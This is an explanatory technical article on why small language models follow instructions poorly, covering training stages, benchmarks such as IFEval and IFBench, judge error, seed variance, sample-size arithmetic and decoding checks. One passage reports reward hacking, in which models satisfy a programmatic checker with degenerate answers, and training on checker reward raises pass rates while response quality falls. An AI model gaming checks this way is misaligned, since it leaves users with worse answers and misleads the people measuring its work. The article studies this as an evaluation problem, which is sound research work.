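# Finding out why a small language model follows instructions poorly: experiments on model size, data and training budget

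## The possible causes and why they are hard to separate

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a request asks while meeting its conditions, such as answering in under fifty words or as a table. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Small models, here those with up to about 4 billion parameters, need little compute to run, but many of them follow instructions badly. Their size is sometimes the cause, but a mistake in almost any of the other choices developers make in turning raw text into a working assistant can produce the same result.

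A team that wrongly blames model size will pay for a larger model when better training examples would have fixed the problem. In alignment research, which aims to make models act as people intend, researchers may also conclude from a failed experiment on a small model that the method doesn't work, when the real problem was, for instance, that training stopped too early.

### From raw text to a working assistant

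Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The resulting base model contains a good deal of information about language and the world, but it has been trained only to continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example, chosen to illustrate this, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. Two of the possible causes of poor instruction following arise at this stage: the size of the model, which developers fix before training starts, and the pretraining part of the training budget, meaning how long the model trains and on how many tokens.

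The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by hired labelers. The examples can be too few, too narrow in range or carelessly made. The fine-tuning budget can also be wrong, as can settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights.

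Many developers then train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. In the method of Ouyang and colleagues, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to predict which response they would prefer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model (now called the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty helps keep the policy close to its starting point. If the reward model gives high scores to bad responses, the policy will learn to produce them. Even when the scores are accurate, a badly set penalty or the wrong number of updates can lead to poor results.

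The last stage, decoding, does not change the model's weights. A program picks tokens one at a time using the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that usually follows an instruction will sometimes fail by chance. The program also puts markers around the request to show where the user's turn begins and ends, and it stops generating when the model produces an end marker. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, the base models and the instruction-tuned models use different end markers. A program that checks for the wrong marker can keep generating after a good answer is complete and add nonsense to it.

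Current training recipes often have more stages than this outline. The table of contents of *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model family, lists two further stages between pretraining and SFT, and preference tuning between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model whose developers began post-training with distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one), then tuned it on preferences, then alternated reinforcement learning with more SFT and averaged the weights of successive versions. A recipe like that uses fine-tuning data at several points, each time on a model that earlier stages have changed.

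### One symptom, several causes

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters. The model and its numbers are invented. The developer fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples for 600 steps, each of which updated the weights once using 64 examples, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The test has 500 prompts whose requirements a program can check. At temperature 1, the model met every stated requirement on 190 prompts, a pass rate of 38%. A released model of about the same size has a pass rate of 55%.

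In one of the invented failures, the model is asked to summarise a notice in at most 30 words and writes an accurate summary of 74 words. In another, it is asked for an object with two fields in JSON (a strict, machine-readable format) and stops before the closing bracket. In a third, it is asked to translate a question into French and answers the question in English.

Every cause on the list could account for the first of them.

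| Possible cause | Where it enters | How it could produce the 74-word summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Before pretraining | The network lacks the capacity to track length while it composes |
| Pretraining budget | Pretraining | Training ended before the base model linked stated numbers to lengths |
| Instruction data | SFT | Few examples state a limit, or their responses exceed it |
| Fine-tuning budget and settings | SFT | The examples are good, but the updates were too few or too small |
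| Reward model | Reward modelling | Longer responses receive higher scores |
| Reinforcement learning settings | Reinforcement learning | Too many updates wore away a habit that SFT had instilled |
| Prompt format and decoding | Use | The program misses the stop marker and the text runs on |

An even simpler possible cause of the broken JSON is a cap on output length. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a test of eleven models on one prompt, first with a deliberately tight limit of 1,500 tokens and then with 8,000. Eight of the eleven returned invalid JSON at the lower limit, and all eleven returned valid JSON at the higher one. One of the eight has 397 billion parameters, so small size is unlikely to explain the failures. An evaluator who had seen only the first run might have concluded that the models needed more JSON examples in training.

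The third failure, doing the usual task instead of the requested one, looks most like a sign of limited capacity. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested it directly by telling models to pick a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. On a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the 0.8-billion-parameter model of the Qwen3.5 family still gave the right answer 95.72% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 4.15% of the time. They attribute the difference to scale because they held the model family fixed. The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. For the 4-billion-parameter model on a set of science questions, the failure rate averaged 36% over three phrasings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They acknowledge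 that their measurements show when models fail but not why, and that prompt sensitivity, learned task patterns and decoding remain possible explanations.

The type of failure also doesn't show whether a model's size is the cause. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, found that the same kinds of failure, including disobeying the task specification, were among the most common for every model. The small models had them more often. Two failures of a single model can have different causes. Ouyang and colleagues guessed that their models hedged too much partly because the reward model had learned to favor humility from labelers who were instructed to reward it. They guessed that the same models accepted false premises because few prompts in the training data contained any.

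### Why the causes travel together

The natural response is to change one thing and see what happens. Arithmetic gets in the way. An epoch is one full pass over the training examples, and the batch size is the number of examples that go into one step, so

steps = epochs × examples ÷ batch size.

For the invented model, 600 steps at a batch size of 64 cover 38,400 examples, or 1.92 epochs of the 20,000. If the developer doubles the data to 40,000 examples and keeps the number of epochs at 1.92, the run takes 1,200 steps, and any improvement could come from the new examples or from the extra updates. If the developer keeps the number of steps at 600 instead, the run covers only 0.96 of an epoch and uses each old example about half as often as before. Doubling the batch size to 128 keeps both steps and epochs unchanged, but each update then averages over twice as many examples, and the old learning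 rate may no longer be suitable. Adding data therefore always changes at least one of steps, epochs and batch size, and the experimenter has to choose which to change and report that choice.

The field's terminology can obscure the difference between the amount of data and the amount of training. *Task–Specificity Score* (2026), a study of how to select instruction data, fine-tunes base models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters on fractions of a dataset, from 5% to all of it, and calls these fractions training budgets. Diagnosis requires separate terms because using fewer examples for the same number of epochs also reduces the number of training steps.

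Size is hard to separate from other causes in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs on 12,725 prompts, with a batch size of 32 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 8 for the 175-billion-parameter one. By the identity above, the small model took roughly 6,400 steps and the large one 25,450, four times as many. The learning rates also differed. There were presumably practical reasons for these choices, but they mean that comparing the two SFT models doesn't isolate the effect of size.

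The causes are even harder to separate in released models, because the small and large models in a family may also differ in training budget or method. Google DeepMind pretrained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter version on 14 trillion. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on an open family from the Chinese developer Qwen, describes a four-stage post-training process for the flagship models. For the models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, it describes distillation from larger models, which takes less compute.

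### Comparing released models and running an ablation

Such a comparison is observational because the investigator looks for patterns in models as their developers made them. *FinChart-Bench* (2025) tested models that read financial charts, and several did badly because they failed to follow instructions. Most of these had fewer than 3 billion parameters, which suggested a lack of capacity. But every model fine-tuned on charts was also among the poor performers, which suggested that overly aggressive fine-tuning had damaged an ability the models once had. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) found a gap of about 9 percentage points between DeepSeek and Qwen models in one kind of failed output on mathematics problems. It describes the gap only as an association between particular configurations, not as an effect of the model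 family.

An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed. It takes more compute because it requires training at least two models, but if the difference in their scores exceeds the noise, it can be attributed to that ingredient. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses this design, although it studies the traces that training on a text leaves behind. It compares a treated version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with a control, and both went through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with identical settings.

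*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows how much training can change a model's performance at a fixed size. After SFT, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 12.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A further 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised this to 14.2%. A further 100 steps of self-distillation, in which the model serves as its own teacher, lowered it to 2.5%, and the average answer grew from about 22,000 tokens to 36,000. A score that appears to track whether answers had the required form fell from 61.3 to 5.8. These results come from mathematics problems, so they give little direct evidence about how well a model follows word limits or produces JSON. Still, a tester who saw only the self-distilled model could easily have concluded that 1.7 billion parameters were too few.

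The best-known evidence that size does not explain everything dates from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of three sizes with SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning, and called the results InstructGPT. Labelers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. By this measure, they preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Some of the labelers had also produced the training data, but labelers who had produced none of it ranked the models in much the same way.

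So size alone could not explain instruction following. Size may still matter, because the models compared differed in both size and training, and the result showed only that the training outweighed the smaller model's disadvantage in size. The same paper gives a cleaner measure of the training by comparing models of equal size, where labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, which they note makes it easier to see the effect of policy size.

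The invented developer has only an observational comparison so far, in which its model scored 38% and the released model scored 55%. Because the two models are about the same size, a shortage of parameters is a poor explanation for the 17-point gap, though it may well help explain why the better model still fails on 45% of the prompts. The released model probably differs in its pretraining, instruction data, fine-tuning budget and reward model, and perhaps in the prompt format and sampling settings used to measure its score. The developer can't tell from the two scores how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

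## Measuring the failure and the smallest difference that can be trusted

The 17-point gap between the invented model and the released one depends on what the test counts as a failure and on chance. Both scores would shift a little if the developer drew new prompts, and either score could shift a lot if someone retrained that model and changed only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Until the developer knows the size of those shifts, they can't tell whether a better score came from the change they tested or from luck.

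### Checking requirements with a program

The invented test resembles IFEval, which *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three requirements that a short program can check, such as a length or a keyword. Its prompt-level score is a pass rate like the invented model's, while its instruction-level score counts each requirement separately.

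The size of the gap between two models depends on whether we score single requirements or whole prompts. Suppose every prompt has three requirements and one model meets each of them 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all three on 0.7³, or 34%, of the prompts. A model that meets each requirement 80% of the time will meet all three on 51%. A 10-point gap on single requirements therefore becomes a 17-point gap on whole prompts. *ComplexIF* (2026), which presents a harder benchmark built on conversations of several turns, found that models had difficulty meeting several requirements at once but violated early requirements no more often than recent ones.

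Both scores have a strict and a loose version. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON, which fails the strict check but passes the loose one. A model whose loose score is far above its strict score is mostly producing compliant answers with extra text around them, which is a smaller problem than ignoring the request. If another program has to read the output, only the strict score matters. The invented developer's 38% and the released model's 55% can be compared only if both come from the same version.

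IFEval is now a poor measure for most purposes. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that many leading models scored above 80% on it, some with only 2 billion parameters. They argued that models had overfitted to its 25 types of requirement. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement, such as counting, copying and manipulating words. The requests come from real chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each requirement suited its request. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. An earlier version of the same model met 94.2% of IFEval's requirements on output format and 7.0% of IFBench's requirements on words. If the invented developer's 20,000 examples include requirements of the IFEval types, the model's IFEval score will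 partly measure practice on those types.

No single benchmark had replaced IFBench by late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, used IFBench as its only test of instruction following, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026). The September 2026 version of the company's Intelligence Index no longer includes it. On the program-checked half of *ComplexIF*, the strongest of 14 models met every requirement on fewer than half of the tasks, and most models passed fewer than 30%. *LIFT* (2026) adds requirements on content and requirements that apply to only part of a response, whereas IFBench's requirements apply to the whole response.

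A test that nearly every version of a small model fails can't show which version is better, so a harder test isn't always more useful. On IFBench, Yoon and colleagues measured 22.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which leaves room for the score to rise or fall. Liquid AI, which develops small models, also offers *IFStruct*, a test of structured output such as JSON. It reports that its 350-million-parameter model can outscore the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 after reinforcement learning on a separate set of training tasks for the benchmark. Liquid AI was testing its own model on its own benchmark, but if the result holds, a good score on structured output may depend more on recent training on similar tasks than on model size.

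A pass rate also has a floor above zero, because some responses meet a requirement by accident. In *DIAL* (2026), five models scored about 10% on IFEval when the requirements were left out of the prompts. The invented developer can find its own floor by running the 500 prompts without their requirements and still scoring the responses against those requirements.

### Scoring with another language model

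A program that counts words doesn't measure whether they answer the question. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model, a request that it answered well, with an average quality rating of 9.33 out of 10 from three language models. When they added the requirement that the answer contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received full credit from the checker but a quality rating of 2.00. A developer who tracks only the pass rate can also miss a decline in quality when training a small model. After the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with the checker's result as the reward, its IFBench score rose from 22.2% to 41.4%, but its average quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and its responses shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

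Simple rules can catch some of this. In the scoring for *Jais 2* (2026), an Arabic-centred model family, a response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many stated requirements it meets. For the rest, evaluators usually have a strong language model judge the response, either by rating it or by checking it against a list of criteria. *ComplexIF* recommends programs for format requirements, because they give the same result every time, and judges for open-ended ones. It advises using the judges' scores to rank models and giving little weight to the absolute values.

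The reason for that advice is easy to work out. Suppose a judge passes a share *a* of the bad responses and fails a share *b* of the good ones. If the true pass rate is *p*, the measured rate is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The measured gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the judge's two error rates. With both error rates at 10%, true pass rates of 38% and 55% would be measured as 40.4% and 54%, a gap of 13.6 points instead of 17. The better model still scores higher as long as the judge has the same error rates on both models.

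A difference between two scores can come from a bug in the evaluation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and had a judge assess their grammar on 58 items. Fine-tuning seemed to make one model's grammar worse, but the program that split up the responses had a bug that left a stray marker at the start of correct answers, and the judge failed them for it. With the bug fixed, the results showed an improvement, from 32 correct of 57 to 40 of 58. Running the judge more times would not have exposed the error, because it affected one model systematically.

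A developer can check both kinds of judge error. Scoring the same responses twice shows how often the judge's verdicts change. Labelling perhaps a hundred responses from each model by hand shows how often the judge is wrong on each. An error rate of 10% measured on a hundred labels has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The labels should record whether each requirement was met. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found an existing dataset of preferred and rejected responses unreliable for testing, because a preferred response may still break the instruction. It provides 820 cases labelled by requirement, which a developer can use to test a judge before relying on it.

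### Sorting the failures

The developer's 310 failed responses will not all have failed for the same reason, and a single pass rate doesn't show how many failed for each reason. Four checks sort most of them by cause. The order of the checks matters because a response cut off at the length limit can look like a formatting failure or a misunderstood instruction.

| Check, in this order | If the answer is yes |
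|---|---|
| Did generation stop at the length limit? | Output cut off |
| Does the response succeed once surplus text is removed, or contain a good answer in the wrong form? | Format lost |
| Does the model also fail the task when the requirement is taken away? | Task too hard |
| Does it do the ordinary task well but not what the request added or changed? | Instruction misread or ignored |

The 74-word summary is the easiest of the three invented failures to classify, because the model could summarise the notice but did not keep to the word limit. Classifying the broken JSON requires checking the log to see whether the output length limit cut it off. The question that the model answered instead of translating requires another test, with a plain statement to translate. If the model can translate the statement, it probably responded to the question as a request for an answer. If it can't,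 the task is too hard for it.

For failures that remain in the last row, the developer can also test each requirement on its own. A model that meets each requirement separately but fails the combination has a different problem from a model that never meets a word limit.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how much the sorting can change a conclusion. Each of their prompts asked for a specific final line, and they recorded separately how often a model left it out and how often it ran into the length limit. One of their fine-tuned models scored 83.3% on mathematics, against 92.9% for the released model they had started from. When they counted only responses with the requested final line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. Nearly all of the apparent loss in mathematical ability was a failure to produce the requested format, although the responses they dropped may have come from harder problems. A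 second check on different questions supported this. All 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to have lost about 3 points on commonsense questions, but when the same questions were asked in a more constrained answer format, the models gained 1.7 points.

### Separating incompetence from disobedience

The last two rows of the table are the hardest to tell apart, and Farajidizaji and Raina designed their measure for this purpose. They give a model each item twice, once with the ordinary instruction and once with a conflicting one. Besides asking for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, they ask for the opposite of a text's positive or negative sentiment and for twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their conditional failure rate is

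(items with the ordinary correct answer both times) ÷ (items with the correct answer under the ordinary instruction).

Items that the model can't solve drop out of the calculation. An example with ten arithmetic problems and three more invented models shows why this helps. It assumes that a model gives a wrong number under both instructions on any problem it can't solve.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
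|---|---|---|---|
| Solved under the ordinary instruction | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Told to double: correctly doubled | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Told to double: ordinary answer again | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Pass rate on doubling | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Ordinary answer as a share of all ten | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Conditional failure rate | 0 of 4 = 0% | 4 of 8 = 50% | 4 of 4 = 100% |

Models A and B have the same pass rate on doubling, but model A fails only on problems it can't solve, so it needs to get better at arithmetic, while model B ignores the instruction on half of the problems it can solve. Model C ignores the instruction on every problem it can solve, but it can solve fewer than model B, so the two repeat the ordinary answer equally often across all ten problems. A measure that included the problems a model can't solve would therefore rate B and C as equally bad at following the instruction.

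Ten items are enough to explain the measure but far too few to use it, because a model that disobeys half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of obeying on all four of its solved items. A weak model solves fewer items, so it needs a longer test. A model that guesses on four-option questions will also get a quarter of them right by luck, and some of those will be counted as solved. The formula counts only repeats of the ordinary answer as failures. A model that tries to double 12 and writes 26 has not failed by this measure, so the share of correctly doubled answers should be reported too.

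For the two tasks with fixed answers, Farajidizaji and Raina also avoid format failures. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and take the most probable one instead of letting the model write freely. The conditional rate can also be used for the invented model's word limits. There it is the share of notices on which the model breaks the limit, counted only among those it can summarise well without one.

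### Error from the sample of prompts

Once the developer has chosen a measure, it can work out how much the score varies by chance. The 500 prompts are a sample from all the prompts it might have written. For a pass rate *p* on *n* prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the resulting error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a pass rate of 40% and 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/500), or 2.2 points. The invented model's 38% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 42%. With IFBench's 300 prompts, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and with 36 prompts it would be 8.2 points. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recalls an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500, which is unsurprising given the large standard error with 36 samples.

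The formula treats the prompts as independent, but often they are not quite. IFBench has about five prompts for each type of requirement, and a model that can't count syllables will fail all the syllable prompts. Its 300 prompts therefore provide less information about requirements in general than 300 unrelated prompts would. Sampling more responses to each prompt doesn't solve this. Liquid AI's published IFBench results for small models use five responses per prompt, 1,500 in all, which reduces the random variation from sampling but still covers only 300 prompts.

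Prompt sampling error is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap in the invented comparison. The standard error of the difference between two pass rates of about this size is 3.1 points if the prompt samples are independent.

### Error from the training seed

None of these calculations include the variation from training the model again with a different seed. The seed usually sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights, neither of which reflects the quality of the recipe. Published error bars often leave this variation out. Yoon and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over three runs, both for the models they trained and for the models they started from. The starting models had no new training, so their spread can't come from training seeds.

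Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they directly measured how much scores vary between seeds. They trained one configuration three times with the same data, settings and number of steps, changing only the seed. They scored all three runs on the same 1,000 questions and always took the most probable token, so none of the variation came from sampling the responses.

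| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Responses without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The average moved by 7.7 points in the control, more than any effect of data or recipe measured until then. This invalidated five conclusions that had already been written down. Those conclusions relied on the error from the sample of questions, estimated at 3.4 points either way. The variation from training was estimated to be about twice as large.

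Two of the runs are almost identical and one is much worse, which looks more like an occasional failure than steady random variation. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut the share of true statements a model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two answers stayed the same. They interpret this failure as a shift from answering "true" to answering "unknown", not as a loss of reasoning ability.

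Some measures varied less. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the measure closest to instruction following, whether the model ended with the requested line, was among the least stable, so it is risky to diagnose instruction following from single runs. It is uncertain how far this applies to small models. The model in this experiment has 36 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for any one token, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether that design makes seeds matter more.

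Three runs are also too few to measure a spread well. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but the 95% interval around that estimate runs from 2.3 to 27.7. That interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which they aren't if a run occasionally collapses. With ten runs, the upper end of the interval would be less than twice the estimate, instead of more than six times. A developer can learn from three seeds that the noise is large, but three similar scores don't prove that it is small, because if one run in three collapses, there is still about a 30% chance that none of the three will.

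### How many seeds an experiment needs

Suppose a developer compares two recipes by training each with *n* seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

Two demands then fix *n*. The developer wants to avoid mistaking noise for an effect, and by the usual 5% rule it accepts a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It also wants to notice a real effect of size Δ most of the time. To do so in 90% of experiments (a power of 90%), Δ must lie a further 1.28 standard errors above that threshold. So

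Δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × σ√(2/n),

and solving for *n* gives

n = 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)².

The largest effect for which Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the calculation was 6.3 points. With the Greek study's σ of 4.4 points, an effect of that size needs 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² = 10.2 seeds, which rounds up to 11 for each recipe. An effect of 3.2 points needs 39.7, or 40. They could not run that many seeds in either case. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it.

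In the invented example, the standard deviation between seeds is 2.5 points, so two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 6.9 points (1.96 × 2.5 × √2) about one time in twenty. The developer would need 2 seeds per recipe to reliably detect a 10-point effect, 6 seeds for a 5-point effect and 15 seeds for a 3-point effect. With 3 seeds per recipe, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is 6.6 points.

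These numbers are somewhat too low because the formula treats σ as known. A t-test accounts for having to estimate σ from the same few runs, and it needs about 7 seeds instead of 6 for the 5-point effect. With 2 seeds per recipe the correction is much larger, so the formula's answer is best treated as a minimum.

The 17-point gap with the released model is much larger than this seed noise would produce, provided that the released model's recipe is about as stable. Most single changes the developer might try will have smaller effects, so the developer will need to plan for several seeds or find a way to reduce the noise that takes less compute.

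### Cheaper ways to reduce the noise

The least expensive improvement is to test both versions of a model on the same prompts and compare them prompt by prompt. Prompts that both versions pass, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference, and the difficulty of the prompts largely cancels out. Take another invented pair of models, with pass rates of 40% and 45% on 500 shared prompts. The better one passes 60 prompts that the other fails and fails 35 that the other passes. If *b* and *c* are these two counts, the standard error of the difference is

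√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

which here is 1.9 points. Treated as scores from two separate samples of prompts, the same results would have a standard error of 3.1. The 5-point difference is now more than 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the two trained models very likely do differ. This doesn't show that their recipes differ. With a seed standard deviation of 2.5 points, two runs of one recipe could easily be 5 points apart.

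A developer can also get a rough idea of which benchmarks are noisy from a single training run by comparing the scores of its last few checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of their data. Across benchmarks, the spread in scores among these models closely tracked the spread among the last few checkpoints of a single run (an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect match).

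Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also reduces some of the noise. Heineman and colleagues measured how often small models rank two training datasets in the same order as larger models do. With checkpoint averaging, agreement on the mean score over 30 tasks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. This modest gain requires a few more evaluations.

Checkpoints can't entirely replace seeds, because they all come from one run. If that run has gone wrong, as seed 43 did in the Greek study, averaging its last checkpoints will most likely give a more precise estimate of a misleading score. Heineman and colleagues also studied models that were still in pretraining, using benchmarks that covered knowledge, mathematics and code. The developer would need at least a few seeds to check whether late checkpoints are as informative in the invented model's 600 steps of fine-tuning.

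The choice of benchmark can make a larger difference than either method. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of scores over the last checkpoints, also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether small models would rank datasets correctly (R² = 0.63) better than either quantity alone, neither of which predicted it well. A benchmark with low noise is still no use for comparing models if they all score about the same.

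On MMLU, a large test of knowledge in many subjects, 16 subjects with a high ratio ranked models more reliably than the full set. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions are known to contain errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratio. The invented developer could similarly prune its 500 prompts by removing types of requirement that every version passes or every version fails, and by checking the noisiest types for faulty checkers. It should use earlier models to decide which prompts to keep, before it sees the results of the new experiment. Otherwise it may keep the prompts that happened to favour its preferred recipe.

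Heineman and colleagues got their most striking results by replacing pass-or-fail scores with a continuous one, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This score can rise even if the model still never solves the problem. On one set of mathematics problems, the change raised the signal-to-noise ratio of 1-billion-parameter models from 1.9 to 88.6, and the share of datasets that small models ranked correctly from 51% to 90%.

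This is harder to apply to instruction following, where a request for a 30-word summary has many acceptable answers. The developer could write one good response to each prompt and track its probability during training. A rise would suggest that the model is learning something from the examples, possibly well before the pass rate improves. But the model could assign more probability to the 30-word summary and still generate one of 74 words, so the developer still has to base decisions on the pass rate.

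## Tests that need no training: prompt format, decoding and repeated sampling

Some possible causes lie outside the model's weights, in the program that builds the prompt, picks the tokens and reads the answer. The developer can test these on a finished checkpoint within hours. It makes sense to do so before any training, because a fault in that program will distort every score in later experiments.

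### Five checks on a finished checkpoint

The checks go in order from prompt to score, because a fault at an early step can look like a fault at a later one. For example, a wrong prompt format can keep a model from stopping, so the response hits the length cap and the parser finds no answer. The developer uses greedy decoding (temperature 0) for the first four checks, so that random sampling doesn't affect the comparison.

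| Check | How a fault looks in the outputs | Single change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The reply continues the request, adds another user turn or drifts off the task | Copy the prompt format token for token from a training example |
| End-of-text token | A good answer, then repetition, a new question or stray markers | Add the end marker from training to the list of stop tokens |
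| Length cap | Text stops in mid-sentence, or JSON lacks its last bracket | Raise the cap fourfold |
| Answer parser | The raw text contains a good answer that scored zero | Rescore the saved outputs with a more tolerant parser |
| Decoding | The same prompt passes on some samples and fails on others | Compare sampling with greedy decoding |

A chat template is the fixed text around each request, including the turn markers, line breaks and any standing instructions. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer after one exact sequence of tokens, and a missing line break can be enough to change the response. Developers should compare token IDs rather than printed text, because two prompts that look the same can split into different tokens. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety, and found that their program could insert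 the start-of-text marker twice for two of the models. They judged this harmless where the program only compared fixed answer options, but it may not be when a model writes freely.

Some templates also contain a switch that changes how the model answers. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer directly. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions averaged 53.5% on competition mathematics with thinking on and 15.8% with the same weights and thinking off. Long reasoning probably helps less with keeping to a word limit than with solving a mathematics problem, but a developer who compares two models in different modes can still mistake the effect of the mode for an effect of training.

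A model may keep writing after a good answer for two reasons, which can be distinguished by measuring the probability of the end marker right after the complete answer. If the probability is high, the model is producing the marker but the program isn't stopping there, whereas a low probability means the model never learned to stop. This is often because the training code used the same token to end the text and to pad short examples to equal length, then excluded that token from the training objective. Fixing this requires retraining, but not a larger model or better examples. The self-distillation study also lists repetition, corrupted text and missing end tokens among the signs of collapse, so if they persist with the right template and stop tokens, the training run is the next thing to check.

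A length cap can also apply to the prompt. The program that Li and colleagues first used cut prompts longer than 2,048 tokens from the end, which could remove the question when a prompt contained several worked examples. They changed the program to cut from the beginning, fixed seven other bugs and compared the old and new scores for all 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. The average change was under 2 points whether the prompt had no examples, three or five, but individual scores changed by as much as 51 points. Most of the largest changes came from prompts that had five examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The developer can check for truncation by printing a few of the longest prompts exactly as the model receives them.

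Another of the bugs was in the parser, which looked for a yes-or-no verdict only in the first 64 to 96 characters of a response. Even after the fix, when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the parser failed on an average of 12% of responses on a hate-speech benchmark, and on 52% in the worst combination. Counting unparsed responses as wrong answers hides these failures, so the two need separate counts. Verma lists the extractor, the decoding settings and the sample size among the first things to check when a score can't be reproduced.

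Suppose that the first four checks find nothing wrong with the invented model and its pass rate stays at 38%. That leaves decoding.

### How decoding settings break a constraint

At each step the network gives every possible token *i* a score *zᵢ*, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature *T* divides the scores first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

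A temperature below 1 widens the gap between the probabilities of likely and unlikely tokens, and one above 1 narrows it. For example, a JSON answer might have 20 positions where only one token keeps it valid. If the model at *T* = 1 gives that token a probability of 99% and a single wrong token 1% at each position, 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of sampled answers are valid. At *T* = 0.5, the odds at each position rise from 99 to 1 to 99² to 1, and 99.8% of answers are valid. Raising the temperature to *T* = 1.5 lowers the share of valid answers to about 40%.

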